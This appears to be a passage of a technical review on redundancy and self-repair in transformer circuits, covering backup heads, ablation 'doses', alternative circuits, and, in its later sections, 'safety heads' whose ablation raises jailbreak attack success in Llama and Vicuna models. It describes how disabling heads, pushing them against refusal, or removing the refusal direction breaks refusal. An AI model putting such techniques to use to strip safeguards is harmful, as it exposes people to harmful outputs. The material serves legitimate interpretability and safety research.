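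The two accounts agree on more than their wording suggests. Even in Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backups are not fully dormant, and their importance grows gradually. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups attend less to names that the name movers copy. This is a standing negative response to the main signal, which Ahmad and colleagues would expect, even though the backups as a group favour the right name throughout.

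Even a completely dormant backup can fit the linear law. In the made-up model that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, ablating the backup lowers the output by (1 − q) × w, where q is 1 with the main heads present and 0 without them. With q as the dose, this is a straight line with own value w and gain −w. The backup contributes nothing in the intact model because the two terms cancel. One Mistral neuron comes close to this case. Its fitted own value is 0.095 and its gain is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing until the core signal weakens.

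The disagreement is therefore about what happens when the signal is only partly lost. The next table compares three made-up components. The first two follow the linear law, and the third switches on only when most of the signal is gone.

| Dose | Opposes the answer at first (own −0.1, gain −0.4) | Silent at first (own 0.4, gain −0.4) | Switches on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
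| +½ | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Removing the signal raises all three contributions by 0.4, so a complete ablation shows the same compensation in each case. The last two components also have identical contributions before and after. Only a partial reduction distinguishes those two, because the switch hasn't yet responded at +½.

The measurements at intermediate doses favour a gradual response, at least for the components that Ahmad and colleagues chose. But the researchers averaged their scores over hundreds of pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, and these doses were spread evenly, its average contribution would also rise in a straight line. Dose curves for individual prompts would better test whether the response is gradual.

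Gupta and colleagues provide evidence that reduced opposition from suppressing heads explains only part of the compensation. In the intact GPT-2 XL, these heads took 0.41 logits away from the right name. Removing ten name-copying heads reduced this suppression by 0.32 logits, while the total repair was 0.97 logits. Even if the suppression had disappeared entirely, it would have explained less than half of the repair. This is compatible with the linear law, which allows a component's contribution to rise from zero or change sign, but it shows that "released opposition" is misleading if taken to mean only that harmful contributions shrink.

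Gupta and colleagues also removed the copying heads' output from the input of selected backup heads, while leaving it available to the rest of the model. The backups' average contribution hardly changed, although it had risen when the copying heads were fully ablated. The backups therefore seem to react mainly through other components. Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of weights covers only direct connections, so it would miss this indirect response.

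Ahmad and colleagues say they would be proved wrong by a genuine switch, a component that barely responds to the main signal in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They write that nothing in their work rules this out. They also note that they studied one judgement at one position in the text, and that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how they selected components. They do not calculate what share of all self-repair their counterweights supply.

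Many known compensators probably respond continuously to the main signal, including several that researchers had called dormant, but the evidence does not show that all of them do. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that this might also explain why refusal sometimes partly recovers after an attack on the refusal direction, but they tested no safety behaviour.

### Why two ablations can disagree

Even if some backups do switch on, two sound ablations of the same component can disagree because they deliver different doses. To see by how much, suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that the core neuron has activations of 5 and −1 on a pair of statements and an average activation of 2.6. A counterweight reads the neuron with a gain of −0.4 and has an own value of −0.1. The table gives the apparent self-repair, which is the rise in the counterweight's contribution. A fixed replacement that gives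 the true statement a dose of −0.67 gives its false partner +0.67, because the two statements lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.

| Method | True statement | False statement | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Mean ablation | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Testing only true statements would show twice as much self-repair with zero ablation as with mean ablation, while testing only false ones would show the opposite pattern. Testing both kinds equally makes the two methods agree on average, but only while the response stays linear. At doses like the −7 in the earlier example, the response has probably levelled off, so the averages may differ.

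This application to ordinary ablation is inferred and was not tested directly. The tests of the line used swaps that moved the two statements of a pair in opposite directions, whereas ordinary ablation uses a fixed replacement, which gives both statements the same value.

A more general result also suggests that the replacement matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that activation patching, which works like resample ablation, measures a component's own effect mixed with interactions that depend on the state of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and the replacement, and become negligible when the model's response between the two is nearly linear. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, they can make a component look irrelevant or exaggerate its importance.

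It therefore makes sense to try more than one replacement. Li and Subramani ran their main circuit experiments with zero ablation and then again with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares the effect of removing a fixed set of heads with the effects of patching the same heads in two directions. Where the prompts come in natural pairs, researchers can also report the dose that each ablation gave. Two results that seem to conflict might then turn out to fit the same relationship between dose and effect.

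## When several different circuits explain the same behaviour

Backup heads compensate when other heads are removed. But even in an intact model, one behaviour can have several valid explanations. Researchers can search the same model twice for the circuit behind a behaviour and find two circuits that have little in common, although both pass the usual tests.

These searches are usually for connections rather than whole heads. A connection carries one component's output to a later component's input. Each head has three inputs, two that set its attention pattern and one that supplies the information it passes on, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections.

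### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The simplest way to get two valid circuits is an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The paper illustrates them with a one-layer model in which two heads, here called X and Y, feed a later component. The table gives that component's output.

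| Gate | X and Y present | X only | Y only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most automatic searches corrupt parts of a working run and keep the parts that matter. This finds both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates, but not of the OR gate. A greedy search tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that make little difference. If it starts with X, it removes X, because Y keeps the output at 1. Y is then essential, so the search keeps it. If it starts with Y, it keeps X instead. A gradient method scores each input while the other is intact, so both score close to zero and the method can remove both. Other methods learn an on-off switch for every connection at once. They must keep one input to preserve the output, but the penalty on size removes the other. Which one they keep depends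 on the starting values of the switches.

The paper's remedy is a second search that restores parts of a corrupted run. Connections that only the corrupting search finds count as AND inputs, those that only the restoring search finds count as OR inputs, and those that both find count as ADDER inputs. This works only if the two searches keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise the larger circuit contains extra ADDER inputs that look like AND or OR inputs.

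In GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by the usual search. On the Mary-and-John task, the OR gates almost always took their inputs from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads, while the AND gates combined different classes. This fits the idea that heads of one class can substitute for each other. But the proportion of OR inputs varied with the search method, so these results don't show how common OR gates are in the model. For two of the three search methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the usual ones, so a faithfulness score may not favour a circuit that includes both branches.

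Heads can also fall between an OR gate and an ADDER gate, as the pair in the two-head example does.

### Circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits, mainly in GPT-2 small. They left the model's weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for each connection, with every closed connection carrying zero. After finding one circuit, they returned to the intact model and searched again, with an added penalty for reusing connections:

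search loss = task error + λ₁ × circuit size + λ₂ × performance of the rest of the model + λ₃ × overlap with earlier circuits

On the Mary-and-John task, this produced circuit A with 1,158 connections and circuit B with 1,289. Each uses less than 4% of the model's connections, and each chose the right name on every prompt. They have only 96 connections in common:

overlap = connections in both ÷ connections in either = 96 ÷ 2,351 = 4.1%

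Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%. Across nine sets of prompts, which also covered grammatical agreement and Python documentation, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0% and accuracy from 91% to 100%. Without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%. The searches also found many different circuits in Pythia-160M, but those averaged only about 80% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task.

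Circuits A and B contain mostly the same components but connect them differently. Each includes around 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components that appear in at least one circuit appear in both. For the Python task, 93% appear in both. So the low overlap does not show that one set of heads can replace another.

B also isn't a backup for A, so having two valid circuits doesn't make a model robust to the loss of one. When Chen and colleagues removed only A's connections, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 missing connections were crucial to B or the rest of the model interfered with it. The search made this outcome more likely because it penalised circuits that left the rest of the model able to do the task. By contrast, removing GPT-2 small's three name movers barely lowers its performance.

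Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active during normal operation, not only after damage. The connections exist in the undamaged model, and finding B did not require removing A first. But the test of each circuit sets more than 96% of the model's connections to zero, so it shows only that the circuit can do the task alone, not that the intact model uses it.

The alternatives also have a small common core. Over 20 searches with the penalty, the Mary-and-John circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a shared mechanism, but a circuit made of just those 11 connections scored over 90%, and 20 independent choices of 3% of the connections would almost never have even one in common.

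A chain of three connections, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one late head, and then to the output, was enough for 86.7%. The late head is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. The chain supplies the information this head passes on, but not the inputs that set its attention pattern. With those inputs at zero, the head should attend evenly to every token. Since "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, it would then lower John's score more. This explanation is inferred from the wiring. If it is right, the small circuit solves the task by a crude count of the names, whereas the head attends selectively in the intact model, so a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different method.

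Chen and colleagues conclude that no single component is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. The chain alone can't explain this, because breaking one link disables it as completely as breaking two. Removing all three from the circuits they had found cut those circuits' average accuracy on the whole task to 52%, and when they searched again with all three excluded, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. They found working circuits without the three connections only after treating sentences with different name orders as separate tasks, so whether the three together are indispensable depends on how narrowly one defines the behaviour.

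The overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they must reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two Mary-and-John circuits was 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when low-overlap circuits exist. It concerns a simplified transformer without normalization, and it makes three further assumptions:

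- The connections' contributions to the logits approximately add up.
- On every prompt, the full model's preferred answer leads by at least some margin, and the circuits' logits stay within half that margin of the full model's logits.
- There are two sets of connections that overlap little and make nearly the same total contribution to the logits.

The theorem states that both sets give the same answers as the full model. But its last assumption is already that the two low-overlap sets exist, and the assumption before that already makes them close to the full model. The proof only has to show that such small changes can't alter the winning answer. For example, if the top answer leads by 3 logits and each answer's logit changes by less than 1.5, the top answer stays ahead.

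The appendix gives a counting argument that matching sets must exist because there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs. This only shows that two circuits match each other, so both could still differ from the full model. The argument also fails when there are many prompts. The proof counts one removable connection per head and MLP layer, which makes 12 × 13 = 156 in GPT-2 small and allows at most 2^156 circuits. Even if we track only two logits per prompt and round each to one of two values, 78 prompts allow 2^156 different outputs, so a match is not guaranteed on a larger test set. The theorem therefore adds little to the evidence for multiple circuits, which comes from the searches.

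### Different circuits, same computation

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The rule stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. Three greedy searches for each model and word set gave 75 circuits.

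The circuits' connections seemed to vary with word frequency, but the differences had almost no effect on what the circuits could do. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, compared with 38.5% for repeated searches within a band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Adding the connections common to at least three conditions instead also restored nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

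The researchers also swapped the internal state at the last token between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that state came from the same band.

Different circuits can explain the same behaviour because information can often take several routes through a model. If a head's output reaches a later component both directly and through an intermediate one, a greedy search may be able to delete either route but not both. A small change in the test words can then determine which route the search keeps.

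Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits that perform the same function, and independent pathways within the model. Their results directly support the first two but are merely compatible with the third, so even finding 75 different circuits is not good evidence that a model has spare mechanisms.

The result also depends on whether circuits are evaluated by component or by connection. Many studies choose a circuit's connections but test it with every outgoing connection of the chosen components intact. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all conditions reached only 12% accuracy by themselves, but about 97% when the other outgoing connections of the same components were restored. A component-level test would therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. For the same reason, circuits A and B look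 similar as lists of components but very different as lists of connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers to follow two rules. The opening token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The copying results therefore probably reflect a shared mechanism, although the tests could have missed small differences between bands.

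A search can also make the opposite error and report one circuit where the model uses several. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, the usual search averages scores over all prompts and returns one circuit, so it can't reveal when a model handles two kinds of prompt differently. Li and Subramani instead find a circuit for each prompt and build the task's circuit from components that recur in a chosen share of those circuits.

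### The same neurons under two ablations

The ablation method can determine whether the same components seem to belong in the explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect.

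The two results are compatible because the neurons' activations are nearly constant across questions, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical difference between questions of only 0.12. Zero ablation removed a fixed signal that the answer depended on, whereas resampling replaced it with nearly the same signal. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero would be an extreme dose for such neurons. The group matters for answering, but there is no evidence that it carries information about a particular city.

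Yavuz then studied two-step questions in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". Across the three models, copying activations changed the answer in this way in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer.

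Changing either subset was enough to change the answer, so these subsets are not alternative ways of producing it. If they were, like the inputs to an OR gate, both would have to be disabled to break the behaviour. The result also does not require any special redundancy. If two neurons can each shift the balance by 4 logits, either one can change an answer that leads by 3, but both are needed to change one that leads by 6. The data fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. However, Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data and did not check the separate subsets by having the models generate full answers.

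### What an auditor can infer from one circuit

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a circuit that reproduces 95% of some behaviour. The auditor can infer that the circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts, with the ablation method and output measure used. But the model could still have other ways to produce the behaviour, and could still use components outside the circuit.

A circuit that also passes the necessity test may not be the only explanation, since circuits A and B both passed it. Repeating the search with different starting points and a penalty for overlap can reveal alternatives, and testing each circuit on the other circuits' prompts can show whether the differences matter. An auditor who wants to disable the behaviour must remove the circuit from the full model and check whether the behaviour remains, including on new kinds of prompt, because a search that favours small circuits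 may have left out a second mechanism that produces it.

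## Safety heads: why removing them gives conflicting results

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that disabling just one of the 1,024 attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat raised the model's attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. If refusal can depend so heavily on one head, redundancy does little to protect it. But in other experiments, including some by Zhou and colleagues, refusal survived the removal of several apparently important heads. The experiments differ in how researchers chose the heads, how they disabled them and which models they tested, so it isn't immediately clear what the results imply about redundancy.

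### What the importance score measures

To choose the head, Zhou and colleagues gave every head a score for each harmful request. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the head:

score of head h = sum over tokens t of p(t) × log[p(t) ÷ p_h(t)]

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and p_h(t) is the probability with the head disabled. The score, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if disabling the head doesn't change the probabilities and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different.

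The score doesn't record which way the probabilities moved. In the made-up example below, "I" begins the refusal "I cannot help with that", "Sorry" begins another refusal, and "Sure" begins an answer.

| State of the model | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Head A disabled | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| Head B disabled | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

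Disabling head A only changes the wording of the refusal, while disabling head B makes the model almost as likely to answer as to refuse. Yet A's score is more than three times as high as B's. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably leans towards compliance. That may often be true, but it is an assumption, so a high score only makes a head a candidate safety head. Their evidence about safety comes from then disabling the highest-scoring head and counting how many harmful requests the model answered.

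They chose this head separately for each request, so the figure of 0.64 means that for most requests, the search found some head whose loss was enough to break refusal. It doesn't measure the effect of losing one fixed head. They also ranked the heads over whole datasets, by how much disabling each one changed the main patterns in the model's final-layer activations. This score also ignores the direction of the change. Disabling the top head from this ranking for every request raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on one dataset and 0.58 on another. So a single head can matter a great deal in this model, although disabling most of the others had a negligible effect.

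The size of the effect depends on the prompt format. The 0.64 comes from a bare question-and-answer format. When Zhou and colleagues used Llama 2's official chat format with a one-line system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the intact model answered no harmful requests, and disabling the head raised the rate to a little over 0.3.

The rates also depend on a simple judge, which counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases and wasn't very short or repetitive. The list included ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so the judge probably missed some harmful answers. It could also have counted an evasive reply as an answer if the reply used none of the listed phrases.

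### Even attention and shrunken outputs

All these results come from even attention, which makes a head average over the whole text so far. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking the heads' outputs almost to zero. They disabled one to five heads at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat and in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on the same base model. The table gives the average rise in attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, in that order.

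| Model | Heads chosen for | Even attention | Shrunken outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | The whole dataset | +0.68, +0.63 | +0.02, 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Each request | +0.46, +0.50 | +0.22, +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | The whole dataset | +0.11, +0.33 | +0.13, +0.08 |
| Vicuna-7B | Each request | +0.20, +0.33 | +0.15, +0.10 |

In the first row, making attention uniform raised the attack success rate by 0.58 to 0.72, depending on the dataset and the number of heads. Shrinking the outputs of the same number of heads never changed the rate by more than 0.03. A researcher who only shrank outputs would have concluded that Llama-2-7B-chat has no small group of heads that matters for refusal across requests.

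The contrast is weaker in the other rows. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads for each request, shrinking one head's output raised the attack success rate by 0.07 and 0.03 on the two datasets, while shrinking three raised it by 0.32 and 0.41. The increase from three heads is more than three times the increase from one, as one would expect if other heads compensate when only one is shrunk. But the rate can also jump this way when several independent losses add up to enough to turn refusals into compliance. In Vicuna, the two methods had similar effects on MaliciousInstruct.

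The two methods compared in the first row involve largely different heads. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the ten heads that ranked highest under even attention had very little overlap with the ten that ranked highest under shrinking. The heads ranked by even attention were also more consistent across datasets. The comparison therefore seems to mix two differences, which heads are disabled and how they are disabled, and the averages can't separate the two.

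Spreading a head's attention evenly doesn't seem to weaken safety by damaging the model as a whole. Llama-2-7B-chat kept most of its performance on five ordinary language tasks, and it typically scored higher than after two standard methods of weight pruning. Removing more heads did cause general damage. Attack success peaked at about three heads and then fell because the model began to produce nonsense, which the judge counted as a failure to answer. A falling attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean that safety has recovered.

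Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast in a different safety behaviour. Llama-2-7B-chat sometimes starts to comply with a harmful request and then changes course partway through. On replies that started this way, the intact model's attack success rate was between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. Making attention even raised the rate to between 0.68 and 0.76, while shrinking raised it only to between 0.40 and 0.51.

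### Attention weights from before safety training

The attention heads that matter for refusal may not be the ones that safety training changed. Zhou and colleagues replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of its base model, the version from before chat and safety training, and left everything else as it was. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model.

So refusal doesn't depend much on whatever safety training did to the attention weights. It can still depend on attention, because the restored heads still select information as they learned to in pretraining, which a head with even attention can't do. A plausible reading is that pretraining produces heads that pick up signs of harm, and safety training mainly trains other parts of the model to turn those signs into a refusal. The experiment doesn't test this reading directly, but it would fit another of their findings,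 that the safety heads of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna overlap considerably, although different developers fine-tuned the two models.

If this interpretation is right, searching for safety heads by comparing a model's attention weights before and after safety training could miss the heads that refusal relies on most.

### Missing signals and misleading ones

The strongest evidence that refusal can survive the loss of safety heads comes from an attack study, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026). In that study, zeroing up to 20 identified heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models.

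The results may conflict because the rest of a model can compensate for a missing signal but not for a misleading one. Suppose a made-up model refuses whenever the outputs of three heads add up to more than zero. On a harmful request, head A contributes 3 and heads B and C contribute 1 each, for a total of 5. On a harmless request, all three contributions are negative, and A's is −3. If a researcher sets A's output to zero on a harmful request, the total is 2 and the model still refuses. If the researcher instead replaces A's output with the −3 it produces on a harmless request, the total is −1 and the model answers. This requires only that several heads carry the same signal, not that the model repairs itself, because B and C contribute the same amount throughout.

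Making a head attend evenly to every word could produce a misleading signal of this kind. A head that normally attends to the dangerous part of a request would instead average it with all the other words, and its output might resemble what it produces for a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that average attention weights fail to capture the harmful feature. They also suggest that redundancy may hide the effect of shrinking a head's output.

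On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, the missing signal in this example has a dose of 0 and the misleading signal has a dose of −1. Real heads may not match these values, because zeroing a head can deliver a strongly negative dose, and the dose from spreading a safety head's attention evenly is unknown. The explanation is therefore an inference from the pattern of results.

Some evidence from other interventions supports this explanation. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, pushed the outputs of a small group of heads against refusal. This broke refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while doing the same to random heads had much less effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also one of the three models that kept refusing when Srivastava and Panda zeroed heads. But the two studies chose different heads, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

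Removing outputs alone can break refusal if the set of heads is large enough, so a strict version of the explanation is wrong. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for a set of heads whose joint removal would matter, instead of scoring heads one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set contained 8.9% of the heads, or about 91 of 1,024. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 60% on requests like those used in the search, and from 7.9% to 60% on a separate benchmark. It also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so part of the increase in attack success may reflect general damage.

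Neurons mattered more than heads in that study. Removing 0.3% of the model's neurons and no whole heads raised the attack success rate to 96%, with about half the loss in MMLU accuracy. Refusal often survives the loss of a few heads, perhaps partly because neurons can still produce it from the information that remains. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but if it is true, a count of spare heads understates a model's redundancy against the removal of heads and overstates its redundancy against other kinds of damage.

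They also tested sufficiency by keeping only about three heads and 1.4% of the neurons. The stripped model had an attack success rate of zero. This is weak evidence of a complete refusal mechanism, because a model that can produce only refusals, or only nonsense, would also score zero.

### Different rankings of heads

Results may also conflict because researchers remove different heads. "Safety head" can mean a head whose removal changes the model's output, a head whose own output points towards refusal, or a head that attends to safety instructions, and these may not be the same heads.

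Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how much they attend to the system prompt, but a head can attend to an instruction without contributing to refusal. The system prompt also comes at the start of the input, so the ranking may have picked up some of the idle heads that attend mainly to the first token. Sok and colleagues could usually remove such heads without harm, and zeroing them would leave refusal intact even if no other heads compensated. Leaving the first token out of the ranking would test this conjecture.

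In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much their outputs contribute along the refusal direction. Masking the outputs of the top-ranked heads weakened refusal in four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two studies therefore removed head outputs from the same model and reached opposite conclusions. The number of heads may explain part of this, since Huang and colleagues' example for Llama-3-8B-Instruct involves 50 heads, compared with at most 20 in the attack study.

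Even the studies that did break refusal disagree about where the safety heads are. Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found them in the middle and later ones. The results may differ because some methods measure a head's direct effect and others its total effect. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction roughly measures its direct effect, which favours heads close to where the refusal forms. Disabling a head measures its total effect, so early heads that many others rely on rank higher. Both rankings could be correct for different parts of the same process.

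The studies also differ in their prompts. Zhou and colleagues left out the system prompt when they searched for safety heads, because they regard it as a separate source of safety. When they gave two base models, which had no safety training, a prompt with safety instructions and a few example exchanges, the models answered at most 5% of the harmful requests. A model that has lost some safety heads may therefore still refuse harmful requests because its prompt tells it to behave safely.

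### Different models

Models differ in how much they depend on individual heads. On MaliciousInstruct, spreading attention evenly in heads chosen over the whole dataset raised the attack success rate about six times as much in Llama-2-7B-chat as in Vicuna. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, Vicuna already answered 27% of harmful requests before any heads were removed, so it had fewer refusals to lose. Since the two models share a base model, the difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

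Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because the results conflict even for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The choice and number of heads probably matter more, and they are enough to explain why two experiments that removed head outputs gave opposite results. It is less certain that misleading signals do more harm than missing ones. That explanation is the most interesting for the question of redundancy, because it implies that spare heads protect a model against missing signals but offer little protection against misleading ones. To test it, researchers would have to apply both kinds of ablation to the same heads of the same model, with the same prompts, and measure how strong each ablation is.

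### Heads that go on registering harm

Redundancy in detecting harm is different from redundancy in refusing. Yin and colleagues found that when a model fails to refuse a disguised harmful request, many of its heads still respond to it much as they do to an undisguised one.

They measured how much each head contributes to the refusal direction at the end of a request, using harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and disguised versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. Out of about 10,000 attempts to disguise a request, only 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 378 for Llama-2-7B-chat had a plain version that the model refused and a disguised version that it answered.

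For each head, they compared the spread of contributions on two kinds of request:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the head's contribution on the two kinds of request. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. Yin and colleagues kept the heads that respond quite differently to harmful and harmless requests, with an overlap below 0.5. They then used the same cutoff to check whether the disguise changed each head's response.

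| Heads | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, little changed by the disguise | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, weakened by the disguise | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, strengthened by the disguise | 17 | 19 |

Most of the heads that respond to harm therefore kept responding after refusal failed. The weakened heads were concentrated in the earliest layers, and most of the strengthened ones were in the middle layers.

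Yin and colleagues suppressed the strengthened heads on disguised requests and measured the average size of the heads' contributions in the middle layers. It fell by 14% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18% in Llama-2-7B-chat, so the strengthened heads supply some of the persistent signal, but other components must supply most of it. The disguise had already reduced this activity to 72% and 56%, respectively, of its level on plain harmful requests. The measure is also unsigned, so a push against refusal counts the same as a push towards it.

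It isn't clear that the strengthened heads respond to harm. Yin and colleagues traced the heads' responses back to individual words and found that the weakened and strengthened heads responded similarly to the harmful request. The text added to disguise the request lowered the weakened heads' contributions and raised those of the strengthened heads, so some of the extra activity may be a reaction to unusual wording. The 80 and 43 heads that hardly changed are better evidence that the model still detects harm.

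Yin and colleagues used the persistent signals to build a detector of harmful requests that reads the model's internal activations and needs no training. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed harmful requests against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Over ten datasets, the detector averaged 0.888 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to spot harmful content. With Gemma-2B, the detector scored 0.853 and the model's own refusals scored 0.470. The detector did less well with Llama-2-7B-chat, at 0.752.

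These scores show that the models contain usable information about harm that their replies don't reflect. They don't validate the strengthened heads in particular, because the detector uses a much wider set of components. The detector also requires access to the model's internals. The study describes refusal with a single direction and leaves out the MLP layers when it classifies heads.

Many redundant copies of a harm signal may therefore not help if refusal depends on a few components that an attacker can influence. A model could have dozens of spare heads for recognising a dangerous request but very few for refusing it.

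### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at any token, whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the working and settled at about the level of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

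Those last tokens are a fixed marker that ends the working, so information about the request has to reach them through attention. To find the heads responsible for the drop, the researchers passed each head's output at that point through the classifier by itself. This measures the head's direct effect on the classifier's score instead of on a token's logit. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score.

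Zeroing the heads selected with a 3% cutoff brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, two of the intact models answered 32% and 31% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Zeroing more heads, with a 10% cutoff, more than doubled the classifier's refusal score. The researchers did not generate replies in that case, because removing so many heads can make the text break down.

They name self-repair as one reason the gain may be limited, though they did not measure it. If refusal-suppressing heads compensate for each other as the two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small do, removing some would leave a stronger refusal signal for the others to suppress. Zeroing a head can also harm unrelated abilities, since its output may carry information for several tasks.

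For these reasons, the researchers preferred to retrain the models. From about 40,000 training examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drop in the refusal score. Training on these alone brought the two models' attack success rates on JailbreakBench down to 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% for training on the full set. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by one percentage point or less.

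Refusal-suppressing heads could also explain why removing safety heads sometimes has no effect. If a group contains some heads that promote refusal and others that suppress it, removing them all could leave the refusal rate unchanged even though each one affects it. Zhou and colleagues' scores don't distinguish the two kinds because any change counts as important. A ranking by attention doesn't distinguish them either.

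Results from models that take images as well as text hint at such opposing effects. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes that a small set of heads is critical to safety, after zeroing 32 heads whose activity best separated safe from unsafe inputs. But zeroing random heads made the models refuse more often, while their general ability declined. The random sets may have included heads that suppress refusal, or the damaged models may have refused whatever they could no longer handle. Measuring whether each head pushes towards or against refusal before removing it would help distinguish these explanations.

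## Many components, one refusal direction

Models often continue to refuse after losing several safety heads. But if all the heads that contribute to refusal add to the same direction in the residual stream, an attacker can remove that direction without knowing how many heads there are. This is a strong reason to doubt that spare heads protect refusal, although refusal in some models depends less fully on a single direction than the best-known result suggests.

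### A difference of averages

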